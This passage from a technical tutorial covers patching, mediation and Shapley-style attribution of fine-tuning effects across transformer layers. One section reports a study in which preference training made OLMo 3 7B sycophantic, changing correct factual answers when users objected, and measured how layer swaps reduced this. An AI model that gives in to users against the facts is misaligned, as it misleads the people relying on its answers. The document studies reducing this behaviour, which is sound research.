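The first term rescales everything that was already there. The formula also applies to the difference between two logits. Suppose layer 20's change adds 3 logits to the brace's margin at the old scale and makes the final state 10% longer. If the margin was −5, it becomes (−5 + 3)/1.1 = −1.8, a rise of 3.2. If it was +4, it becomes (4 + 3)/1.1 = 6.4, a rise of only 2.4.

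Rescaling also makes the indirect effect depend on how one computes it. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) subtract the direct effect from the total effect of patching a component. They measure the direct effect by replacing the component's output just before the final normalization. One can instead measure the indirect effect separately, by giving the later layers their changed outputs while the component keeps its original output. The two methods agree if the scale stays fixed, but not in general.

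Suppose the final state has two entries, (0, 4), and the outcome is the first entry divided by the state's length. A layer adds (3, 0), and later layers add another (3, 0) in response.

| | Scale fixed at 4 | Scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's own vector only | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Later layers' response only | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Both minus the layer's own vector | 0.75 | 0.23 |

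With a recomputed scale, the indirect effect is 0.60 when measured separately but 0.23 when obtained by subtraction, even though the later layers do the same thing in both cases. It seems best to compute both routes at the base run's scale and list the effect of rescaling as a separate term. This gives 0.75 for the direct route, 0.75 for the indirect route and −0.67 for rescaling.

Poonia and Jain's main result does not depend on this. They changed one word of a persona in the system prompt, such as "good student" to "bad student", and patched layers of Llama 3.2 1B as it answered multiple-choice questions. The first few MLP layers had large total effects, but only MLP layers near the end had direct effects. Much of this follows from the architecture. Patching the first MLP layer at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. That word comes long before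 the answer, so anything the layer writes there can reach the readout only through a later attention layer.

### Two directions of patching

The gap between layer 1's two effects, 5 and 7, has a counterpart in ordinary activation patching, which uses a clean prompt that produces the behavior and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to check whether the behavior returns. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to check whether the behavior breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if a behavior needs both of two components, only noising finds each of them, and if either is enough, only denoising does.

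Vaidvanathan and colleagues identify the results of denoising and noising as standard quantities from mediation analysis. Denoising gives the component's pure indirect effect, while noising gives its total indirect effect, which also includes the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Noising is the more common way to rank components, so most published rankings include this interaction, though researchers usually don't mention it.

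How much this matters depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on the grammar task, 0.603 on a test of gender bias, and 0.513 on a task about which years can follow a given year. On the name-choosing task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In larger models, the correlation was even lower on the year task and on the name-choosing task with unrelated names, with a low of 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

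The name-choosing heads show what goes wrong in each ranking. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and there are 144 heads in all.

| Head | What it does | Pure effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
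| L8H6 | steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Restoring L9H6 in the corrupted run helps the model more than restoring any other head except L9H9, yet corrupting it in the clean run slightly improves the answer. Ranking heads by total effect therefore puts L9H6, one of the three main copying heads, near the bottom. Four backup heads that copy names also fall, from ranks 4 to 12 by pure effect to ranks 15 to 128 by total effect. Ranking by pure effect instead underrates the nine heads that detect the repeated name or supply information for detecting it. All nine are in the top 26 by total effect, but only L5H5 is by pure effect, because a restored detector has nothing to detect in a prompt with no repeated name.

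Using more similar prompts would make the rankings agree, but wouldn't necessarily make them better. When the prompts differ only in that the two names are swapped, the interaction almost disappears, but L5H5 and the other three heads of its type then fall outside the top 26 by total effect. Averages also hide large variation across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the pure effect's standard deviation was larger than its mean.

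The size of the interaction has an exact formula. Let δ_M and δ_B again be the changes in the component and in its bypass, and let Ψ be the later computation. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. The interaction is the effect of moving along δ_M on one side of the parallelogram minus the effect of the same move on the opposite side. Integrating along both sides gives

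interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The curvature bound quoted earlier follows by replacing the average with the maximum. As a check, let Ψ(h) = h², starting from 0, with δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives 2 · 2 · 3 = 12, and the four runs give 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. In GPT-2 small, when Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved a head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

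### When the model changes instead of the prompt

Vaidvanathan and colleagues change the prompt and keep the weights fixed. When the comparison is between a base model and a tuned model instead, copying a tuned activation into the base run corresponds to denoising, and copying a base activation into the tuned run corresponds to noising. The same algebra relates denoising to noising in both settings.

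The curvature formula carries over only in part, because the later layers may now have two sets of weights. Write E(W, r) for the effect of replacing a component's base output with its tuned output when the later layers have weights W and the rest of the stream is r. Then

interaction = E(T, r_T) − E(B, r_B) = [E(T, r_T) − E(B, r_T)] + [E(B, r_T) − E(B, r_B)]

The second bracket keeps the later weights fixed and changes only the surrounding stream, so the formula and the bound apply to it. The first bracket measures how differently the tuned and base layers respond to the same replacement, and no bound on curvature limits it. In the two-layer network, the stream around layer 1 is 0 in both models, so the second bracket is 0 and the whole interaction of 2 comes from the first. A component's importance can therefore differ between two checkpoints even when their early layers are nearly identical.

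Patching between two checkpoints also limits the reference to the base model, whereas patching between prompts lets the researcher choose a corrupted prompt that exposes a suspected mechanism, as the unrelated names exposed the detectors. If the base model already detects the repeated name as well as the tuned model does, patching between the two will not reveal the detectors, even if the behavior depends on them.

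Laubrock swapped residual states between a base model and its fine-tuned copy, at the positions after the text that the models had to judge. The two directions gave clearly different results. In one test, copying the tuned model's states at layer 12 into the base model lowered the base model's sensitivity score to −0.48, far below the tuned model's own score of −0.04. Copying the base model's states into the tuned model at layers 6 to 12 only partly restored the tuned model's sensitivity. So the pure indirect effect was larger than the entire difference between the checkpoints, and the total indirect effect was smaller. The interaction must have opposed the effect, which patching in one direction could not have revealed.

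Elsewhere the interaction is close to zero. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used pairs of addition problems that differ in whether a digit is carried into the column of interest. The researchers patched the states of eight tokens and combined earlier layers from either of two checkpoints with later layers from either one. At layer 27, the interaction between the sources of the earlier and later layers was −0.025 nats (units of log-probability), with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. The later layers of both checkpoints apparently read the carry similarly, though the test had only 15 problem pairs.

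### Self-repair

If later layers oppose a change, its direct and total effects can differ greatly. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2 small's three main name-copying heads, and the correct name's margin fell by only 5% because other heads began copying names and two heads that normally favor the wrong name did so less. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts.

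McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that later layers can compensate for a disrupted layer, which they called the Hydra effect, even in a model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared what each layer's output adds directly to the top token's logit with how far that logit falls when they replace the output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least as much, since the replacement should also disrupt later layers. When they replaced a middle layer's output, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

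They describe two mechanisms with a toy equation, y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x normally equals u, and f is a later layer:

- Erasure: f = −x. The later layer always removes what x adds, so y is 0 whether or not x is present.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while x has its normal value and u otherwise. The later layer supplies whatever is missing, so y is always u.

In both cases, x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less.

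Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Except for the part due to rescaling, self-repair is the downstream-mediated effect of removing the head when that effect opposes the direct one.

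Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven from token to token, and sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from normalization rather than from a response by later heads or MLPs. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final state, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of the head's direct effect. Another part came from a small number of neurons that normally subtract from the head's contribution and stop doing so once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different prompts involved different neurons, so there is no fixed repair mechanism to switch off. They suspect that some self-repair is a side effect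 of putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

A fine-tune usually adds something new instead of removing something old, so erasure is the more relevant mechanism. If the tuned layer 20 directly adds 5 logits to the brace's margin and the base layers after it take away 4, the weight swap shows an effect of 1. An engineer who wants to transplant the layer should use this net effect, but an auditor who looks only at it might overlook a layer whose new weights strongly promote the brace, and whose effect could grow if later training weakened the layers that counteract it. The tuned later layers may already have stopped counteracting it, which is a reason to measure both mediated routes.

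### What path patching fixes and what it leaves out

Mediation analysis at a layer boundary divides the model into two parts, the upstream state and the late stack, and its three terms always sum to the total effect. Path patching gives more detail, but its terms are not guaranteed to sum to the total effect. It holds every component off the chosen path at its value in the reference run. If the reference is the base model, the later layers' new weights have no effect unless the analyst installs them. An earlier layer may also take its tuned value along one path and its base value along another, which is called the recanting witness problem.

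A network with L layers has 2^L paths, because each layer can lie on a path or not. A 32-layer network has about 4.3 billion, even before dividing layers into heads and token positions, so researchers have to guess which paths matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test such a guess by giving all other paths a different input and measuring how much the result changes. They tried this on induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text continues a later "N" with "athan". The textbook account of how two attention heads do this explained only 28.2% of the effect in a two-layer model. They raised the figure to 73.5% by adding paths in several rounds.

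A high score still doesn't show that the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behavior that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority explains the output perfectly, even though it can leave out components that do the same thing. Two paths may also each have a large effect but cancel together, for example if one layer writes a vector and a later one erases it. Such paths can look important when tested separately but unimportant when tested as a pair.

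Automated searches have the same problems. According to *APP* (2025), which speeds up path patching by first pruning the model, methods that repeatedly patch components and discard those with small effects can give noisy results and omit components that work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' backward search likewise missed the backup heads until the researchers disabled the main heads.

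Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream first, then smaller components, and using path patching last to check which components act on each other. When comparing two checkpoints, this means measuring each layer's direct and mediated effects before looking for individual receivers. A layer is worth tracing further if either effect is large, even if the two nearly cancel and swapping the layer's weights has almost no overall effect.

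## Divide the effect among many layers

The four runs at one boundary let us divide the effect between the layers before it and the layers after it. Dividing the effect among 32 individual layers takes more hybrids. For any set S of layers, let v(S) be the outcome when the layers in S have tuned weights and all the others have base weights. If N is the set of all L layers, v(∅) is the base model's outcome and v(N) is the tuned model's, so the total effect is v(N) − v(∅). The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, can count as part of layer 1, and every hybrid should use the same readout.

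A retailer whose average inventory has fallen faces a similar question, because its demand forecasts, costs and algorithms may all have changed. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) describe such a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. They replace old mechanisms with new ones and call those already replaced the change set. In a fine-tune, each layer is a mechanism and S is the change set.

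### Credit depends on what else has changed

In the two-layer network, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 5, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 7. Five ways of crediting a layer give five different answers for the pair:

| Method | Credit for layer l | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it to the base model | v({l}) − v(∅) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove it from the tuned model | v(N) − v(N without l) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
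| Install layers from first to last | v({1, …, l}) − v({1, …, l−1}) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Install layers from last to first | v({l, …, L}) − v({l+1, …, L}) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Shapley value | average over all orders | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Installing layers one at a time gives credits that sum to the total effect, because each intermediate hybrid's value is added once and subtracted once. But the credits depend on the order of installation, which Budhathoki and colleagues say leaves the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

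*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) contains a sequence of this kind. It transplants parameters from a mature 410-million-parameter model into a "floor" checkpoint from a dip during training. Transplanting a single attention head that suppresses the wrong answer closed 67.9% of the gap between the two. Adding the eight strongest components that write the correct name raised this to 88.1%. The contribution of those eight components might have been larger or smaller than the additional 20.2 points if they had been transplanted first.

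The Shapley value averages a layer's credit over all L! orders:

φ_l = Σ_S [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L!] · [v(S ∪ {l}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of layers that excludes l, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before l. For layer 1 of the two-layer network, the formula gives 6, which matches the earlier division of layer 2's output between its weights and its input. Layer 1 adds 3 itself, and its share of what layer 2 adds is another 3.

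Budhathoki and colleagues also found a measure of change that needs no averaging. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, splits into one term per mechanism when it compares the joint distribution of all the variables. This doesn't help with a network because layers are deterministic, so for a given input the divergence between a layer's old and new outputs is zero if they are equal and infinite otherwise. The divergence also counts every internal change, whether or not it affects the outcome. For the distribution of a single target variable, which is closer to our Y, they too use Shapley values.

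### A patching curve is cumulative

Researchers often copy the whole residual stream from one model into the other after each layer in turn and plot the outcome against depth. Each point on that curve is a value of v.

**Claim.** If we run the base model but replace its residual stream after layer l with the tuned model's at every token position, the outcome is v({1, …, l}).

**Proof.** Let M be the model with the tuned embedding, tuned layers 1 to l and base layers after that. M and the tuned model start from the same embedded prompt. If their streams agree before some layer k ≤ l, they also agree after it, because both add f_k^T of the same stream. By induction, M's stream after layer l equals the tuned model's stream. The patched base run also has this stream, because we copied it in. From there, M and the patched run apply the same base layers and readout to the same vectors, so they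 have the same outcome.

The proof requires patching every position and reusing no attention cache from the other model. Patching only one position generally doesn't correspond to any setting of the weights, so the result isn't v(S) for any S.

The curve is therefore cumulative, and a layer's credit in the first-to-last order is the difference between its point and the previous one. If patching after layer 19 raises the brace's margin by 6.0 logits and patching after layer 20 raises it by 6.2, layer 20's credit is 0.2 logits. A layer's credit can be negative if its new weights undo some of the earlier layers' effect.

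Patching in the opposite direction, from the base model into the tuned run, gives v({l+1, …, L}), and the increments of that curve are the last-to-first credits. Each patched run needs to execute only the layers after the patch, so a sweep over 32 layers takes about as much compute as 16 full passes, and both sweeps together take about as much as 32.

### Single, pairwise and higher terms

To see why the methods disagree, we can expand the total effect into interactions. Begin with what each layer does alone and what each pair does beyond that:

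w({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅)

w({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The pairwise term is the interaction from the four-run table, with one layer in each role. For a larger set T, we define w(T) as whatever v(T) contains beyond v(∅) and the terms of all the smaller sets inside T. Inclusion–exclusion gives it directly:

w(T) = Σ_{R ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R)

The sum of these terms over all nonempty subsets T of S is v(S) − v(∅). The empty set's term is v(∅), so it is enough to show that the sum over all subsets, including the empty set, is v(S). In that sum, the coefficient of each v(R) is the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) over all sets T with R ⊆ T ⊆ S, which equals (1 − 1)^(|S| − |R|). This is 1 when R = S and 0 otherwise, so only v(S) remains.

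Adding a third layer to the two-layer network gives a term of every size. Layer 3 adds m times its input to that input, and fine-tuning raises m from 0 to 1, so the tuned layer doubles its input.

| Tuned layers T | v(T) | w(T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14 | 2 |

The triple term is 2 because layer 3 doubles the extra 2 that layers 1 and 2 produce together.

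Each method of crediting layers handles these terms differently. Adding a layer to the base model ignores every interaction. Removing a layer from the tuned model counts each interaction in full for every layer in it, so the credits here sum to 25. Installing layers from first to last credits each interaction to the last layer in it, and the reverse order credits it to the first.

The Shapley value divides each term equally. In any order of installation, w(T) appears at the moment when the last missing member of T goes in. In a random order, each of the |T| members is equally likely to be that one, so

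φ_l = Σ_{T containing l} w(T) / |T|

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to base | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove from tuned | 14 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| First to last | 5 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Last to first | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 9⅙ | 1⅔ | 3⅙ | 14 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding expansion for patching several components of one model at once, so the same way of dividing the effect applies to attention heads and layers.

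A 32-layer model has 32 single terms, 496 pairwise terms and 4,960 triple terms. Measuring the single and pairwise terms takes 529 runs per prompt, which is practical for a modest set of prompts. Subtracting the sum of those terms from the total effect gives the net contribution of all larger interactions.

Theory gives little help in guessing the size of the terms beforehand. Let s and t move the weights of layers i and j gradually from base to tuned, each running from 0 to 1. The pairwise term is then exactly

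w({i, j}) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²v / ∂s ∂t) ds dt

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) uses an identity of this form for edits that delete part of the weights in two layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the interaction was measurably different from zero in three of five versions of the name-choosing task. Bounding the interaction in advance requires knowing how strongly every layer in between can react to a change. Khemais derives a limit on this reaction for a single attention layer, and it held at all twelve sites tested. No one has yet chained the limit through many layers, and doing so would probably give a loose bound, so for now one has to run the hybrids to measure the interaction.

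### Does equal division suit layers in a fixed order?

Shapley's rule comes from games in which players may join in any order. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: the shares sum to the total, two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. These axioms don't account for order, but layer 5 of a transformer always runs before layer 20.

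One can therefore argue for changing the layers in the order the model computes them. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) offer causal ordering as an alternative to Shapley values and call it attribution "along a causal path". Each mechanism's contribution is the effect of changing it after the mechanisms upstream have changed and before those downstream have. Their example is the gap of $7.91 an hour between men's and women's average pay in a 2015 American survey, where education comes before occupation and both come before pay. They used Shapley values for this example and attributed most of the gap to pay differences between men and women with the same education and occupation. For layers, the path method means changing them from first to last, so that each tuned layer receives the same input as in the tuned model.

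Quintas-Martinez and colleagues say the choice between the path method and Shapley values depends on the application. The path method is good enough, and takes far less computation, if a mechanism has about the same effect whatever else has changed. Otherwise, Shapley values account for how the effect depends on the other changes.

The argument from order is weaker than it looks, though, because the last-to-first order follows the same chain of layers and assigns every interaction to the opposite end. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 5 mark requests for data and makes layer 20 turn that mark into a brace. Neither change has any effect alone, but together they add 9 logits. One order assigns all 9 to layer 20, and the other assigns all 9 to layer 5. The order in which layers run doesn't determine whether to credit the layer that writes a signal or the layer that reads it.

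Equal division gives each layer 4.5 logits, which avoids favoring one layer without evidence. But a Shapley value is only a share of the total, and it can mislead an engineer who reads it as a prediction of what editing the layer would do. If the mark had to pass through three more changed layers on the way, all five would be necessary and each would get 1.8 logits, yet restoring any one of them would remove all 9.

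More importantly, the fixed order determines how strange the hybrids are. A hybrid in the first-to-last sequence changes models only once, whereas the hybrids used to compute a Shapley value can alternate between base and tuned layers many times. If we stop a random order of installation at a random point, two neighboring layers come from different models with probability 1/3, so a 32-layer hybrid changes models about ten times on average. The layers weren't trained to work in such a mixture, and if they work badly in it, the Shapley values will include the damage.

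Averaging the two sweeps is a compromise that takes little compute. One sweep gives each pairwise term to its later layer and the other to its earlier layer, so the average splits these terms equally, as the Shapley value does. The two methods differ only on terms involving three or more layers, where the average gives half to the first layer, half to the last and nothing to those between. In the three-layer network, the averages are 9.5, 1 and 3.5, fairly close to the Shapley values of 9⅙, 1⅔ and 3⅙. I would not use more elaborate hybrids unless this average proved inadequate. I would also report both sweeps, because a large gap between a layer's two credits shows that interactions matter there. A small gap is less informative, since a layer's interactions with earlier layers may equal its interactions with later ones.

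### Several mediators in a row

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with a treatment that acts through a chain of mediators. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* asks how heavy drinking raises blood pressure, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as the mediators. If the first mediator can affect the second, the treatment has four paths to the outcome: through neither, through each one alone, and through both. The outcome has the form

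Y(x, M₁(x′), M₂(x″, M₁(x‴)))

with one setting for each path. The effect along a path is the change in Y when its setting goes from untreated to treated, and it can depend on the other three settings. There are eight ways to choose those, so the four paths have 32 possible effects.

Choosing one version of each effect gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, of which exactly 24 equal the total effect. Each of the 24 corresponds to one of the 4! orders in which one can switch the four paths from untreated to treated. With n mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, so three mediators allow 40,320.

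If we split a network into early, middle and late segments and treat the outputs of the first two as M₁ and M₂, the expression above has 16 combinations of settings. Only the eight with x′ = x‴ are ordinary hybrids. In the other eight, the early segment has tuned weights along one route and base weights along another, which is the recanting witness problem. Dividing the effect among layers, which are fewer than paths, avoids this problem but does not show which routes carry the effect of a layer's change.

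Merging paths also reduces the count. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes a split into three parts: a direct effect, an effect through the first mediator (including what it passes to the second), and an effect through the second but not the first. Applied to weights, this means installing the late segment, then the early one, then the middle one. In the three-layer network, the parts are 0, 10 and 4. This split never requires an early segment to have two values at once.

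*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* also proposes averaging all 24 decompositions. For each path, the version with the other settings all untreated and the version with them all treated get a weight of 6/24 each, and the remaining six get 2/24 each, which are the Shapley weights for four players. With one mediator, the averaged effects are what a particular randomized experiment would find, but the paper acknowledges that it has no such simple interpretation for two or more. It suggests reporting how much the versions vary as well as their average. This is sensible for layers too, because a Shapley value of 2 could mean that a layer contributes about 2 in every hybrid, or 20 in a tenth of them and nothing in the rest.

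Researchers often don't know which mediator comes first. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) handles this by replacing each person's own mediator values with random draws from the distribution among people with the same background characteristics. The total effect then splits into a direct effect, one effect through each mediator, and a term for the treatment's effect on how the mediators depend on each other. These parts sum exactly to the total effect, whichever mediator affects the other and even if the mediators share unmeasured causes.

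In one of their examples, smoking during pregnancy raises the risk of asthma only in children with a particular genotype. A program reduces smoking only among mothers whose children lack that genotype, so it prevents no asthma by reducing smoking. Yet the effect through smoking, calculated with independent random draws, is not zero, because the draws match the reduced smoking with vulnerable children. The dependence term corrects the total, but a reader who looked only at the effect through smoking would be wrong about the mechanism.

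Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, apply these effects inside neural networks. Their mediators are vectors for concepts such as "climb" or "left turn", and a leftover term absorbs dependencies among them. They have to model what a concept's vector would have been if the concept had been present, because no run of the network produces it. With a base and a tuned checkpoint, we have both versions of every layer and know the order of the layers. We therefore don't need to draw a layer's output from other prompts, which would lose the match between prompt and state.

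### Costs and sampling

Running all 4.3 billion subsets of 32 layers would take 16 months for a single prompt at a hundred hybrids per second. Grouping the layers into eight blocks of four leaves only 256 subsets, and many hybrids share their early computation. There are two possible streams after the first block, four after the second, and so on, so saving these streams reduces the work to 510 block evaluations, or about 64 full passes.

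To estimate Shapley values for single layers, one samples orders instead:

1. Shuffle the 32 layers.
2. Starting from the base model, install the tuned layers in that order and record how much the outcome changes at each step.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each layer's changes.

The credits sum to the total effect for any number of sampled orders. If one saves the previous hybrid's streams, each step reruns only the installed layer and the ones after it, so an order takes about 16 full passes. A layer's standard error is the standard deviation of its changes divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the two-layer network, layer 2's change is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1 and 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.1.

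Running each order in reverse as well gives much more accurate estimates. The pair divides every two-layer interaction equally, as the two sweeps do, so the choice of order adds error only through interactions among three or more layers. In the two-layer network, a single pair gives exactly 6 and 1. For an average over many prompts, drawing a new order for each prompt is also more efficient than running many orders on a few prompts. Running one order and its reverse on each of a thousand prompts takes about 33,000 passes. Gradient estimates can take far less compute, but they approximate the effects of the hybrids.

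In *All for 1-Bit*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of players by working in two stages. They compress a language model's weights to one bit each and need to decide which layers should get more of a fixed storage budget. Compression errors pass through later layers and interact, much as fine-tuned changes do. They first estimate Shapley values for whole layers by sampling, using the model's prediction loss, and then divide each layer's budget among its parts. The second stage measures how much each part distorts the output of its own block, which takes less computation but no longer gives the part's share of the effect on the model's predictions.

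### Why grouping layers changes the answer

Layers 2 and 3 of the three-layer network have a Shapley value of 4.5 when treated as one block. As separate players, they get 1⅔ and 3⅙, or 4⅚ together. The difference comes from the triple interaction of 2, which the players share equally, so the two layers get two thirds of it as separate players but only half as a block. Splitting a component into more pieces can therefore raise its combined share of a positive interaction without changing the network, so one should choose the groups before looking at the results.

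Grouping has a larger effect when one adds layers to the base model, because adding a layer alone leaves out all of its interactions with other layers, and grouping restores those within the block.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* includes swaps of both kinds. Two copies of the 32-layer model OLMo 3 7B received the same preference training, which normally makes the model more sycophantic. One copy was also penalized for relying on an internal direction, measured after layer 17, that represents giving in to the user. The test measured how often a model changed its answer to a factual question when the user objected. The researchers then put layers from the penalized copy into the ordinary one, so the ordinary copy serves as the base model and v(N) is the penalized copy's score.

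Swapping a single layer located before the penalty recovered up to 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, while swapping one after it recovered none. Swapping five adjacent layers recovered up to 76%. The best five-layer windows ended at layer 17 or 18, where the weights of the two copies differed most. All the hybrids stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary copy's average on six benchmarks, so the swaps did not reduce sycophancy by damaging the model's general abilities.

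Simple addition could explain the jump from 20% to 76% if each of the five layers recovered about 15% on its own. If they averaged 8%, interactions among them would account for nearly half of the window's effect. Telling these cases apart requires the sum of the five single-layer scores for the same window. Measuring the outcome as a rate can also create interactions.

The layers after 17 may contribute only once the earlier ones have changed, as layer 2 does in the two-layer network, so their zeros don't rule out a contribution. They may also account for some of the 24% that the best window left unrecovered. One could check this by putting the ordinary copy's later layers back into the penalized copy and seeing whether sycophancy returns.

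Where the groups begin and end matters as well as their size. Eight fixed blocks of four would put layers 13 to 16 in one block and layer 17 in the next, so any interaction between layer 17 and the other four would appear as an interaction between blocks. A sliding window of five layers finds the cluster wherever it lies, but neighboring windows share four layers, so their scores can't be added up to give the total effect.

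## Estimate with gradients when exact runs are too many

Swapping the tuned version of each of 32 layers into the base model takes about 16 forward passes per prompt, which is practical for most analysts. The amount of compute becomes a problem when they divide layers into smaller parts. With 14,336 neurons in each layer, a 32-layer model has about 459,000 neurons to swap. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them from one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. However, the analyst has to assume that the outcome changes in proportion to each weight.

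### One slope per layer

Give each layer l a number s_l that moves its weights from their base values (s_l = 0) to their tuned values (s_l = 1):

θ_l(s_l) = θ_l^B + s_l · Δθ_l, where Δθ_l = θ_l^T − θ_l^B

The outcome is now a function Y(s_1, …, s_L), and it equals v(S) when s_l is 1 for the layers in S and 0 for the others. A weight swap moves one s_l from 0 to 1 and records the change in Y. The first-order estimate takes the slope at 0 and assumes that it stays the same all the way to 1. By the chain rule, that slope is

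∂Y/∂s_l = Δθ_l · ∂Y/∂θ_l

or each weight's change times the outcome's gradient with respect to that weight, summed over the layer. Summing over fewer weights gives the estimate for one head or neuron.

In the two-layer network, Y = a + k·max(a − 1, 0), and fine-tuning raises a from 0 to 3 and k from 1 to 2. At the base model, the slope of Y in a is 1, so the estimate for layer 1 is 3 · 1 = 3. The slope in k is 0, so the estimate for layer 2 is 0. The exact swaps give 5 and 0. The estimate for layer 1 is 2 too low because the base model's layer 2 responds only when a exceeds 1, and the slope at a = 0 doesn't reflect that threshold.

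### The gradient includes every downstream route

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the version for activations, which multiplies the change in an activation by the outcome's gradient with respect to that activation. Nanda compared two prompts, but the method also works with two checkpoints. Let d again be layer l's own-weight effect, and let g(l+1) be the outcome's gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the layer. Then d · g(l+1) estimates the effect of the weight swap. This estimate can be more accurate than the weight version because d is exact and only the later layers are treated as linear. Replacing d with the whole difference between the two models' outputs at layer l estimates the effect of activation patching instead.

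The backward pass computes g from the last layer to the first:

g(l) = g(l+1) + J_lᵀ g(l+1)

J_l is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's output with respect to its input. The first term is for the part of a change that passes layer l in the residual stream, and the second is for layer l's response to it. Repeating the step down to layer l+1 gives

g(l+1) = (I + J_{l+1})ᵀ … (I + J_{L−1})ᵀ g(L)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path from layer l to the readout. The estimate therefore already includes the direct path and all effects mediated by later layers, so adding a separate estimate for the later layers' responses would count those effects twice.

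Setting J to zero in every later layer isolates the direct route. In software, this means stopping the gradient at those layers' outputs while letting it continue through the residual stream. The direct estimate is then d · g(L). At the tuned two-layer network, the slope after layer 1 is 1 + 2 = 3, so the estimated effect of 9 consists of 3 along the direct route and 6 through layer 2. The exact values are 3 and 4, respectively.

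One can also block a single later layer, which *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its original value. The drop in an earlier layer's estimate is the estimated effect of all its paths through the blocked layer. Repeating this for each layer takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results.

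### What happens to interactions

Even without thresholds, a first-order estimate leaves out the interaction between layers, as the linear toy model shows. Its output is 8 with both layers at their base weights, 12 with only layer 1 fine-tuned, 10 with only layer 2 fine-tuned, and 15 with both fine-tuned. The slopes at the base model are 4 for layer 1 and 2 for layer 2. Both match the exact swaps, but they sum to 6, while the total effect is 7. The remaining 1 is the interaction, an effect that needs both changes. Neither slope includes it because each is computed with the other layer at its base weights.

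At the tuned model the slopes are 5 and 3. They sum to 8 because each now includes the whole interaction.

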